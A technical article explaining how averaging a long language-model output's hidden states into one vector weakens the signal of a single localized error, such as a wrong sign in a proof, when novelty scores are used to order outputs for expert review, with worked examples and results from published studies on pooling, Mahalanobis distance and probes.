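# How pooling a long model output into one vector hides localized errors

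## How an output becomes one vector and then a novelty score

Novelty scoring chooses which texts from a language model a person should read first. It usually compresses each whole text into a single vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and compares that vector with those of texts that someone has accepted as normal. The most distant texts move to the front of the queue. A mistake that occupies one line of a long text may barely change its vector.

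A long derivation can look correct and still have one wrong sign in the middle. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics preprints covering 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It withdrew three of them within a day and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction on which the other two depended, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains. OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but a person has to read the rest to check them.

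Reading a model's proof is slow, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that a crucial mistake can sit deep inside a tedious calculation, where it is easy to miss. Scientific American also reported that when a project called First Proof tested several models, paid graders met for two days to do work that takes half a year or more for a typical proof. A novelty score would be attractive for a queue like this one, with hundreds of long texts and few people able to judge them, though none of these accounts mentions one.

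### From tokens to one vector

An output is everything a model writes in response to one request, such as an answer, a program, a reasoning trace or an agent's record of its actions. The wrong sign is a localized error, meaning a mistake confined to a small part of the output. A step is a short stretch of the output, longer than a single word, that counts as one unit, such as a sentence of reasoning or one action by an agent.

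A language model's input and output are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a hidden state, a vector that in large models has thousands of entries. This vector depends on both the token and the text around it (in most chat models, only the text before it), so a minus sign gets different vectors in different equations. An output of $T$ tokens yields $T$ vectors per layer, $h_1, \dots, h_T$, each with $d$ entries. The person building the score picks a layer, often the last.

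Outputs differ in length, though, and the usual distance formulas need one vector of the same size from each. Pooling supplies it by reducing the many token vectors to one. The commonest version, mean pooling, averages them:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A 20-token reply and a 20,000-token derivation both become a vector of $d$ numbers. Each token in an output of $T$ tokens has weight $1/T$, so a single line contributes less to the vector as the output gets longer.

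There are other ways to pool. A last-token summary keeps only $h_T$, because the model computed it with access to all the earlier tokens. Maximum pooling takes the largest value in each of the $d$ dimensions, so different tokens can supply different entries of the result (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026, *Max-pooling Network Revisited*). Attention pooling takes a weighted average whose weights come from the tokens themselves. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a token more weight the better its vector matches a learned query vector.

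The choice of pooling affects which anomalies can still be detected in the pooled vector. *CLAD* (2026), a detector for compressed system logs, combines four kinds of pooling, including maximum pooling to catch sudden spikes, such as a previously unseen error message, and mean pooling to catch drift across the whole window. This design rationale is for logs and would need separate testing on proofs or programs.

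### From one vector to a place in the queue

The pooled vector means nothing until there is something to compare it with. A reference set supplies the comparison: outputs that the builder takes as normal, say a few thousand earlier derivations that experts have checked. The program pools each of them in the same way and computes their average, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how widely the pooled vectors spread in each direction and which entries rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a new vector from $\mu$ in units of that spread. Most work uses its square, which gives the same ranking:

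$$D^2(\bar{z}) = (\bar{z}-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar{z}-\mu)$$

A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix does. Suppose the reference vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, with no correlation between them. A new vector 3 units from the average in the first direction gets a squared distance of $(3/1)^2 = 9$, while one 3 units away in the second direction gets only $(3/10)^2 = 0.09$, because normal outputs often differ from the average by that much in that direction. The formula is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve in $d$ dimensions) to the reference set and giving high scores where that curve is low.

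A small reference set makes the matrix hard to estimate. With $d = 4{,}096$, the matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the set holds 4,096 outputs or fewer. The builder must then adjust the estimate, for instance by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry.

The result is a novelty score, which measures how far an output lies from a reference set. The program sorts the outputs by score, and experts read from the top until they reach the review budget, a limit on the number of outputs or hours of reading. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of such scores and other uncertainty measures, describes the same hand-over, in which a person can rework an output rejected for its score or a stronger model can take over the request.

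The AUROC measures how well a detector's score separates bad outputs from good ones. It is the chance that a random bad output scores higher than a random good one. Suppose two bad outputs score 9 and 4, and four good ones score 7, 3, 2 and 1. The bad output scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, all except 4 against 7, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank good outputs above bad ones.

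AUROC needs no cut-off, but deciding which outputs to read does. If the experts read everything that scores 4 or more, they catch both bad outputs but also read one good output out of four. The false-positive rate, the share of good cases that the detector flags, is then 25%. Raising the cut-off to 8 brings the rate down to zero but misses one bad output. In a queue of 1,000 with 10 bad outputs, a false-positive rate of 25% would mean reading almost 250 good ones. Some papers, such as that of Hofmann and colleagues, treat normal texts as the positive class, so their "FPR95" is the share of foreign texts that pass as normal when the cut-off accepts 95% of the normal ones.

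### What the pipeline was for

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) built nearly this pipeline in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They wanted to detect when a summarizer or translator was given text from outside its training domain. For summarization, they used a model trained on BBC news articles paired with short summaries. They averaged its final-layer hidden states over the tokens of each text, then used 10,000 training examples to fit one Gaussian to the article vectors and another to the summary vectors. Then they gave the model articles from other news publishers, Reddit stories and everyday chat dialogues, and measured how far the pooled vectors lay from the BBC ones.

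On the model's own summaries, the Mahalanobis distance separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.944, and one set of chat dialogues from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.985. Perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability, had AUROCs of 0.424 and 0.851 on the same comparisons. Ren and colleagues raised the AUROC of 0.944 to 0.958 by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text. Results were weaker for translation, where the plain distance on outputs had AUROCs from 0.482 for legal text to 0.935 for subtitles.

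The best of these numbers may be hard to reproduce. Hofmann and colleagues ran the mean-pooled Mahalanobis score on the same kind of summarizer and got only 0.63 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. For the articles themselves they got 0.69, close to Ren and colleagues' 0.65. So the discrepancy is in the output scores, perhaps because the teams fitted their reference Gaussians differently.

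Even taken at face value, the results concern texts that differ from the reference set throughout. A chat dialogue differs from a news report in vocabulary, sentence length and tone, so nearly every token contributes to the shift in the average. In one extreme failure that Ren and colleagues describe, the model was asked to summarize a CNN article and produced only "All images are copyrighted". A derivation with a single wrong sign, however, shares its subject, notation and style with the correct derivations in the reference set. The hidden states after the error may shift somewhat, since each depends on what precedes it, but most of the text would read the same in a correct version. The AUROCs for foreign domains therefore provide almost no evidence about how well the score detects such an error.

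### Strange documents and strange tokens

In *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a token as anomalous if its vector deviates significantly from those of normal tokens. They define a document as anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous token, or if its vector as a whole deviates from those of normal documents. The pooled pipeline checks only the document's vector. Cao and colleagues note that anomalous tokens may make up less than 1% of a document that contains them. Such a document is anomalous by their definition, but its average vector can look ordinary.

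A document score also doesn't show a reviewer where to look. In *DiFA*, Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard method of computing one embedding per document and then applying an anomaly detector, because it judges the whole message or article without identifying which words are responsible. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but an expert checking a forty-page proof would still have to read all of it.

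Ren and colleagues tried to locate the unusual part of a text by removing one sentence at a time, recomputing the text's score, and using the difference as that sentence's score. In their example, a news article with tweets and emojis mixed in, the tweets received positive scores and the main text negative ones. These sentence scores still depend on the pooled vector, so a sentence that barely changes the average gets a score near zero.

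The alternative is to reverse the order of operations. Fujikawa and Sato set out both orders: a detector can pool the hidden states and score the result once, or it can score each token and pool the scores. In the latter case the builder needs an aggregation rule, which turns many token or step scores into one score for the output. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, write it in general form as

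$$S = \mathrm{Aggregate}(s_1, \dots, s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. The rule might be the mean or the maximum, and the individual scores remain available to show a reviewer where to start.

### Novel is not the same as wrong

Finding the unusual line would still not show whether it contains a mistake. If a proof correctly applies a lemma from a distant field, that step scores high because few derivations in the reference set contain anything similar. If the model wrongly expands $-(a-b)$ as $-a-b$, that step may well score low because expressions like $-a-b$ are common.

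The experiments of Cao and colleagues include both situations. One of their collections consists of mostly favourable restaurant reviews, in which they marked harsh words as anomalies. A complaint about the food may be accurate, but it is unusual in that collection. Their method, which scores each token by its distance to the nearest normal token, found these words with an AUROC of 0.83. It reached only 0.64 on grammatical mistakes, which are actual errors. One explanation, from Yan and colleagues, is that BERT, the language model that supplies the vectors in these studies, places "is" very close to "am", so the wrong verb form looks much like the right one. The evidence is thin, with 50 anomalous reviews and 30 incorrect sentences, and the texts are far shorter than a proof or an agent's record. A sign error does resemble a wrong verb form in that both swap one common symbol for another.

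The same problem affects whole outputs. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections and compared the ratings with how close each summary's vector was to the reference set, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.106 among the BBC summaries, where every article came from the familiar domain, and 0.384 when they merged all four collections. Much of that rise probably comes from differences between the collections, because the model summarized chat dialogues far worse than BBC news and the score separates the two. However, the correlation within the chat dialogues alone was 0.352. A reviewer whose queue holds a single kind of output is in the same situation as with the BBC summaries, where distance was a weak guide to quality. *LM-Polygraph* similarly reports that scores of this family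 are good at spotting cases from outside the training distribution but cannot spot ambiguous cases inside it.

Researchers can use labelled examples to train a probe, a small classifier that detects errors from a model's hidden states. Fujikawa and Sato compare several probes on factual mistakes in model answers. A probe can learn to ignore a correct but rare step because the label marks it as correct. A novelty score based on distance from a reference set doesn't use these labels, so it may rank an error below a lot of harmless variation, even when a probe's success shows that the hidden states contain some trace of the error.

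## Why averaging weakens the trace of one wrong step

No novelty score will detect a wrong step that looks ordinary. Even if the hidden states at the step's tokens lie far from anything in the reference set, the average over the whole output can look normal, partly because the other tokens outnumber the strange ones and partly because shifts in opposite directions cancel.

### How the shift shrinks as the output grows

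If an error in an output of $T$ tokens shifts the hidden states of $k$ tokens by $\delta$ along one direction and leaves the other $T-k$ unchanged, the sum along that direction rises by $k\delta$. The mean therefore rises by $k\delta/T$.

Whether that rise is visible depends on how much the means of correct outputs vary anyway. Some of the variation is token noise, the random scatter from one token to the next, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise at each token is independent of the noise at the others, highs and lows partly cancel, and the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The rest is variation between whole outputs. A derivation in number theory differs from one in fluid mechanics on nearly every line, and so does a terse proof from a chatty one. A difference of this kind adds roughly the same offset to every token, so averaging leaves it intact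 however long the output is. If its standard deviation is $\tau$, the shift measured in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{k\delta/T}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/T}}$$

When $\tau = 0$, $z$ equals $k\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, which falls with the square root of the length. When $\tau$ is positive, the term $\sigma^2/T$ eventually becomes negligible and $z$ approaches $k\delta/(\tau T)$, so doubling the output length halves the visible shift. The transition happens at around $T = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ tokens.

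Suppose an error covers 10 tokens, about one short equation, with $\delta = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$. A normal token lands that far out in that direction only about once in 3.5 million. In an output of 1,000 tokens, the error moves the mean by 0.05. Token noise in the mean is 0.032, so the shift is 1.6 standard deviations. If outputs also differ by $\tau = 0.2$ in topic and style, the shift is only 0.25 standard deviations. In an output of 50 tokens, the mean moves by 1, which is 4.1 standard deviations even with the topic and style differences. These differences outweigh token noise in the mean once an output exceeds 25 tokens, and almost any output that needs an expert is much longer than that. The AUROCs in the last column assume that the scores follow bell curves.

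| Tokens in the output | Shift of the mean | In standard deviations, token noise only | In standard deviations, with topic differences | AUROC with topic differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 0.998 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.51 |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Only the differences between correct outputs along the error's direction affect the Mahalanobis distance. If an error produced a kind of token absent from normal outputs, correct outputs might vary very little along its direction, and the token-noise column would then be the better guide. Correct outputs probably vary more along the direction of a flipped sign, because correct derivations contain very different numbers of minus signs.

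For the foreign domains that Ren and colleagues tested, $k$ is close to $T$, so the mean moves by nearly the full $\delta$ at any length. A shift of 0.6 per token is hard to see at any single token, where the noise is 1, but at 1,000 tokens it moves the mean by about 3 standard deviations. Averaging therefore makes a faint difference that runs through a whole text easier to detect than a strong one confined to a line.

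### When the direction is unknown

So far the score has been computed along exactly the right direction, which a reviewer rarely knows in advance. The Mahalanobis distance instead adds up squared deviations over all directions. With 100 dimensions, no topic differences, and a reference set large enough to give the average and covariance exactly, $D^2$ for a correct output is the sum of 100 squared standard normal variables. It has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$.

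The error raises the expected $D^2$ by $z^2$, while the other 99 directions contribute only noise. At $T = 1{,}000$, $z^2$ is 2.5, so $D^2$ rises by $2.5/14.1 = 0.18$ standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a score that measures only the error's direction. At $T = 50$, $z^2$ is 50 and $D^2$ rises by 3.5 standard deviations. More dimensions weaken the signal further. With 4,096 dimensions weighted equally, the standard deviation of $D^2$ is about 90, and even at $T = 50$ the rise is only 0.55 standard deviations.

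Because $z$ is squared here, topic differences also shrink the rise more. If outputs differ by 0.2 in each of the 100 directions, the rise is 1.2 standard deviations at 50 tokens and 0.004 at 1,000. Once topic differences outweigh token-level noise, doubling the output's length cuts the rise to about a quarter.

### Small edits in real text vectors

Most measurements of this effect come from text encoders, models that turn a text into one vector for search or comparison. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used a program to make controlled errors in English texts, such as adding a negation, swapping who did what to whom, or replacing a word with its opposite or a broader term ("bird" for "penguin"). It then tested whether an encoder placed a translation of the original text closer to the original than to the altered version. Random guessing would be right half the time.

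Michail and colleagues altered only one sentence in each text, regardless of length. Averaged over their encoders, accuracy fell by 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs in one collection and by 16.0% in another. This test is easier than a review queue in one respect, because the two English versions share their subject and style, which removes most of the variation between outputs. But it compares texts across languages. They also varied the length without varying the pooling, so part of the fall may come from encoders handling longer texts worse.

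In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), reversing the meaning of a long sentence on funding for Fulbright scholars moved its vector less than a harmless edit did. Inserting "not", so that the sentence meant additional funding may not be available, left the vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. A version that differed by two words but stayed affirmative had a similarity of 0.96.

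The comparison matters more than the 0.98 itself because encoders differ in how close together they place their vectors. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average distance between sentence vectors settled near 0.2 for one encoder and 0.8 for another, although the two perform about equally well in practice.

Training an encoder to be sensitive to facts has not solved the problem. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an encoder tuned to place a text closer to a faithful rewrite than to a near copy with an altered fact. In most of the hard cases, the near copy still ranked first. However, the rewrites averaged 574 words and the near copies 116, so differences in length and style may partly explain that ranking.

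*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) is closer to the novelty pipeline because it used hidden states from a language model. It compared ways of pooling them to measure how much a text concerns environmental, social or governance matters. Mean pooling was not the best method for any of the three subjects. Maximum pooling was best for two, and using the last token was best for the third. However, the task was to recognise a subject, which usually takes up more of a text than a single error does.

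*LMK > CLS* (Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for dilution. The method splits a text into chunks, inserts a marker token between chunks, and averages only the hidden states at the markers. This substantially improved retrieval from long texts. The result is still an average, so with fixed-size chunks, the chunk that contains an error gets less weight as the text grows.

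### Length and variety

Longer texts usually have more varied content as well as more tokens. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating each sentence, appending the sentences that followed it, or appending random sentences from the collection. At ten sentences, appending random sentences reduced the average distance between the resulting vectors about three times as much as repetition did. In a search test, repetition almost never changed a query's nearest neighbour. With following or random sentences, the nearest neighbour stayed the same in only about 70% of cases at two sentences, and in fewer at ten.

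In these results, the assumption that topic differences survive averaging holds for texts that keep to one subject. Such texts stay apart as they get longer, so $\tau$ remains, while texts that mix subjects drift towards a common centre. A long proof on one problem is probably more like a single-subject text, and an agent's record of forty unrelated errands more like a mixed one.

Gao and colleagues also derive an exact relation between variety and loss. For $m$ sentence vectors of length 1, let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of them, and let $C_{\text{mean}}$ be their average distance from the pooled vector. Then

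$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{m-1}{m}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

The more the sentences differ, the less the pooled vector resembles them. But a text that looks uniform by $C_{\text{mean}}$ can still be unsafe to pool, because $C_{\text{mean}}$ is itself an average. Suppose nine sentences have identical vectors and a tenth is at right angles to them. $C_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.2 and $C_{\text{mean}}$ is only 0.09, yet the odd sentence lies at a distance of 0.89 from the pooled vector, while the other nine lie at 0.006. A wrong step is nearly always in the minority, like the odd sentence here, so pooling tends to hide it.

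### Shifts that cancel

Dilution requires a long text, but averaging can also fail on a text of two tokens, as Hofmann and colleagues show with a constructed example. Each normal text has one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, opposite corners of a square, with noise of 0.1 in each coordinate. Each odd text has one token near each of the other two corners, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

Both kinds of text have a mean near $(0,0)$, with the same small scatter. A Mahalanobis score on the means therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and a larger reference set would not help. Yet every token in an odd text is about 2 units, or 20 times the noise, from the nearest place where normal tokens occur. Moving the first token down by 2 and the second up by 2 turns the normal pair into the odd one. In general, shifting tokens changes the mean by the sum of the shifts divided by $T$, and here that sum is zero.

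Averaging would erase word order if each word had one fixed vector regardless of context. "The lemma implies the theorem" and "The theorem implies the lemma" would have exactly the same average because they contain the same words. In a real model, hidden states depend on position and context, so the two averages differ. The example doesn't show how often differences like this nearly cancel in the average.

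### How often averages collapse in practice

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, tested a related worry on real models. Mean pooling keeps the centre of a text's cloud of token vectors and throws away the cloud's size and shape, which the covariance of the tokens describes. Two texts collapse, in their sense, when their centres are close but their covariances differ. Their measure of collapse is

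$$\mathrm{SOCM} = (1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

Here $d_\mu$ is the squared distance between the two centres after scaling each to length 1, and $d_\Sigma$ is a distance between the two covariance matrices. Both range from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the centres are identical and the clouds are maximally different. Ignoring noise, the two-token example scores exactly 1 if we give every token a third coordinate of 1, so that each centre has length 1.

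Hara and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from Wikipedia and compared all 499,500 pairs. BERT, an older general-purpose model, had an average collapse of 0.396. GTE-base had an average of 0.018. It was built from BERT by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Most of the encoders collapsed less than the models they came from, with the exception of all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Across the 12 models in the study, those with less collapse tended to do better on a standard set of 41 tasks (a rank correlation of −0.68).

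Their explanation is that the tokens of one text lie close together in these encoders. Attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each hidden state, tends to make a text's tokens more alike, and more of that similarity remains at the final layer in GTE-base than in BERT. If the spread of a text's token vectors is tiny compared with the length of their mean, their covariance is tiny too. Two such covariances cannot differ by much, so $d_\Sigma$ must be small.

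This result supports using mean pooling to compare articles on different subjects, but it is little evidence that mean pooling can reveal a single wrong step. If the third coordinate in the two-token example is 10 instead of 1, the clouds become small compared with the length of their centres, and the measure drops from 1 to 0.01, below the average for GTE-base. But the centres of normal and odd texts still coincide, so the mean-pooled score still has an AUROC of 0.5. The measure can improve without helping detection because it compares the clouds with the length of the centre, and detection depends on how large the difference between texts is compared with the noise.

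The dilution example gives a similar answer. It compares a correct output of 1,000 tokens with a version in which 10 of the tokens have moved by 5. The two have almost the same centre and covariance, so the measure is below 0.0001 (in 100 dimensions, with the tokens as spread out as its definition permits) and indicates no collapse. But the variance of the tokens along the error's direction, which mean pooling discards, has risen from 1 to about 1.25. If correct outputs all have the same underlying variance, that rise is 5.5 standard deviations. This makes it a more useful signal than the shift in the mean, which is 1.6 standard deviations under equally favourable assumptions.

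The study's setting also limits how far its results apply. Its largest model has 137 million parameters, the pairs are unrelated texts from Wikipedia or a search collection, and Hara and colleagues exclude generation and reasoning from their claims. A novelty score built on a chat model's own hidden states lacks the contrastive training that lowered BERT's figure. When an error is localized, tight clustering may mean that attention has copied information about the wrong step into every token, in which case the mean preserves it. It may instead mean that the wrong tokens mostly encode the text's general subject, in which case $\delta$ is small before averaging.

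### When tokens depend on one another

The derivation assumed independent noise and a fixed number of shifted tokens. Attention undermines both assumptions, with opposite effects on the visible shift.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the similarity between a model's hidden states changes with the distance between tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the correlation faded with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. They attribute this to features that stay active over long stretches of text, as a topic does. Removing such persistent features from the hidden states significantly reduced the correlations, while removing a feature that didn't persist did not.

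Correlated noise cancels less. If $c(j)$ is the correlation between tokens $j$ positions apart, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{T}\right)c(j)\right]$$

If the sum is 4.5, the bracket is 10, the standard deviation of the mean grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, and the shift at 1,000 tokens shrinks from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.5. A correlation that lasts for the entire output is the same as the topic difference $\tau$. Deeper layers, which supply the vectors for many novelty scores, may therefore have more of this noise.

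The same mixing can also strengthen the signal, because a wrong step may shift the hidden states after it. If the effect dies out within 20 tokens, the error affects at most 30 tokens instead of 10, and the shift of the mean still falls as $1/T$. But suppose the error sits halfway through 10,000 tokens and moves every later token by 0.1 in the same direction. Those 5,000 small shifts add 500 to the original 50, so the mean moves by 0.055 instead of 0.005. With the topic differences from before, that is 0.27 standard deviations instead of 0.025, which gives a still weak AUROC of about 0.58. More text after the error would no longer dilute the signal much.

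How far a change reaches seems to depend on the layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo cite experiments by Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), who altered tokens and measured how far away the change still had an effect. The influence fell exponentially with distance in early layers, as in the short-lived case, but followed a power law in deeper layers, which has a much longer tail. If the influence at distance $j$ falls as $j^{-a}$ with $a$ below 1, the shift of the mean falls as $T^{-a}$, more slowly than $1/T$.

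That helps only if the later tokens shift in a common direction, since otherwise their shifts cancel, as in the two-token example. It also doesn't distinguish errors from correct but unusual steps, which change the context for later tokens too.

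## What a last-token summary keeps

A last-token summary need not dilute an error as the output grows. In each layer, attention adds to the final token's vector $v_T$ a weighted sum of the vectors up to that point (leaving out rescaling and the rest of the layer):

$$z_T = v_T + \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{Tj}\, v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{Tj}$ add up to 1 and depend on the text. If a layer gives half the weight to one wrong minus sign, half of the sum comes from that sign, whether the output has 50 tokens or 10,000. One layer can also move information from the sign to the end of its line, and a later layer can move it from there to the final token.

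But nothing in training steers these weights towards errors. Training adjusts the model to predict the next token, which after the last line of a proof is usually an end-of-output marker. The model can often predict that marker from the closing sentence. It also doesn't have to carry an early error forward in case it matters later, since any later token can attend to the error directly.

The earlier dilution example, in which an error shifts ten tokens by 5, gives an idea of how much of that shift the final vector would have to keep. Assume that the final token is as noisy as any other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that topic differences add 0.2 as before. At any output length, a score along the error's direction then reaches an AUROC of 0.9 only if the error moves the final vector by about 1.85, which is 37% of the shift at the wrong tokens. To do better than the mean, the final vector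 has to keep 83% of the shift in an output of 50 tokens, 5% at 1,000 and 0.5% at 10,000, though at 10,000 tokens a score that only just beats the mean is still close to guessing.

Studies that compare last-token vectors with averaged ones disagree, partly because they test for different things. A vector can encode what a text is about but not whether it is correct. It can also encode whether a one-line answer is correct but not that there was an error forty pages earlier.

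### What the text is about

With an unmodified model, averaging the token vectors usually captures a text's topic better than using the last token's vector. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 1.5B on seven search tasks, in which a document's vector should lie close to the vectors of the queries it matches. The mean beat the last token in all 21 comparisons. On a collection of scientific claims, Mistral 7B scored 42.1 with the mean and 0.35 with the last token, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

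The last token does so badly partly because its vector serves to predict whatever follows the document's final word. If a prompt adds "means in one word:" to the end of the text, the next token has to summarize the text. Ding and colleagues combined such a prompt with an existing method that copies the final token's state back to the start of the text between layers. With both changes, Gemma's last-token score on the scientific claims rose from 17.6 to 43.3, and the last token beat the mean under the same copying method on four of the seven tasks.

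The prompt doesn't help much with long documents. On four collections of them, with each document cut off at 512 tokens, Gemma averaged 24.3 with the plain mean and 22.5 with the one-word prompt alone. When Ding and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the mean's score rose to 34.5 and the prompt's last-token score fell to 18.5. The order reversed for short sentences. On sentence-similarity tests with Mistral 7B, the one-word prompt scored 67.9, ahead of the averaging methods.

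The paper's method copies a summary of each sentence to the start of the text, so that early tokens can use information from later ones, and then averages the token vectors. It scored 35.7 on the long documents with Gemma, barely above plain averaging, so nearly all of its advantage over last-token pooling came from averaging.

The documents in Ding and colleagues' study were inputs to the model, whereas a reviewer scores text that the model wrote. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, studied generated text. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions and recorded its final-layer hidden states over 128 generated tokens. Then they checked whether captions of similar images got similar vectors, using a separate image model to measure image similarity. The match improved as they averaged more tokens,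 and the average over all the tokens matched better than the vector at any single position, including the last. Averaging the prompt's tokens did not improve the match, which was only 0.184, compared with 0.410 for the generated tokens.

The advantage of averaging disappeared when Wang and colleagues shuffled the images among the captions, so it didn't come merely from cancelling noise. Different parts of an output seem to hold different parts of its content. The researchers also found that a token's vector can reflect what the model is about to do as well as the token's meaning. Inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer increased the match sharply, although the phrase doesn't describe the scene. By the same logic, the vector at the end of an answer may mostly reflect that the answer is over.

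The comparison closest to novelty scoring favours the last token. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *TEXT-ADBENCH*, fitted ten anomaly detectors to normal texts only and tested them on twelve tasks, such as finding spam among text messages or abstracts from other subjects among psychology abstracts. They took the vectors from nine adapted versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. For six of the nine, the end-of-sequence token had a higher AUROC than the mean of the token vectors, averaged over tasks and detectors. The largest gap was for a version of Mistral, where the end-of-sequence token scored 0.763 and the mean 0.691. For one version of Llama 3, the mean scored higher, at 0.713 against 0.683. A weighted mean performed much like the plain one.

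The adaptation, which used LLM2Vec, may explain part of the disagreement with Ding and colleagues. LLM2Vec retrains a model to produce text vectors and lets every token attend to later ones, so the last token is no longer an ordinary next-word predictor. Length may matter too, since the end-of-sequence token performed best with all nine versions on text messages, which are short.

Xiao and Fan's anomalies were whole texts, and some were still too subtle to detect reliably. Two tasks were to find negative opinions of films among positive ones. On single sentences from reviews, the best combination of model and pooling averaged 0.72 across the ten detectors, but on whole IMDB reviews no combination averaged above 0.57. If detectors using these vectors can barely pick out a review whose overall opinion is unusual, they are unlikely to pick out a long proof with one wrong line.

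### Whether the answer is correct

Probes learn from labelled errors, which makes them better suited than novelty scores to finding where a model's hidden states hold information about correctness. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes at every layer and at many token positions in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. It rose again near the end of the output but stayed below that peak. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions, pronoun puzzles and mathematics.

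| Position of the probe | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, pronouns | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, pronouns | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the output | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the stated answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

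A probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, can only pick up how likely the model is to get such a question right. For Mistral on trivia, this probe worked better than one at the last token of the finished output. Much of what a last-token probe detects may therefore be the difficulty of the question, which is useful for ranking different questions but can't separate a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question.

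The last token is also a somewhat arbitrary choice. Moving the probe back by one token lowered the AUROC for Llama 3 on trivia from 0.81 to 0.75. If some outputs in a queue end with a full stop and others with a line of code, a last-token novelty score would also pick up that difference, which is unrelated to errors.

Orgad and colleagues define the answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the answer is correct, and they used a language model to find them. This definition works when the whole output answers one short question. But a proof has such tokens on almost every line, and a long factual answer has some in every claim, so there is no single best position to probe. They also compared only single positions and did not test an average of the hidden states. Their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*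 (2026) builds on their finding and probes mainly the tokens that name the subject, the property in question and the answer, again in short question-and-answer pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tried their averages on mathematics and science problems, using vectors of the reference solutions in place of images. A mixture of the beginning, middle and end of an output matched these vectors better than any one part did. They take this as a sign that the mixture captures something relevant to correctness. But the measure gives higher scores when problems with similar solutions are placed close together, and a derivation with one wrong sign still resembles the reference solution to the same problem. They caution that the measure does not show whether any particular output is correct.

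In another experiment, more relevant to factual errors, Wang and colleagues ran text written by a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, through Qwen3-14B. As they averaged over more tokens, the match with the images first improved and then got worse. One of these texts places Poolbeg Generating Station, which is in Dublin, near Toronto. They suggest that such statements clash with what Qwen3 has learned. OLMo3's hidden states showed no such decline on its own text, so a score built on the hidden states of the model that made a mistake might miss what a better-informed model's hidden states would show. This is still a hypothesis, since the curves average over many captions and don't compare accurate texts with inaccurate ones.

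### Whether an earlier step contains an error

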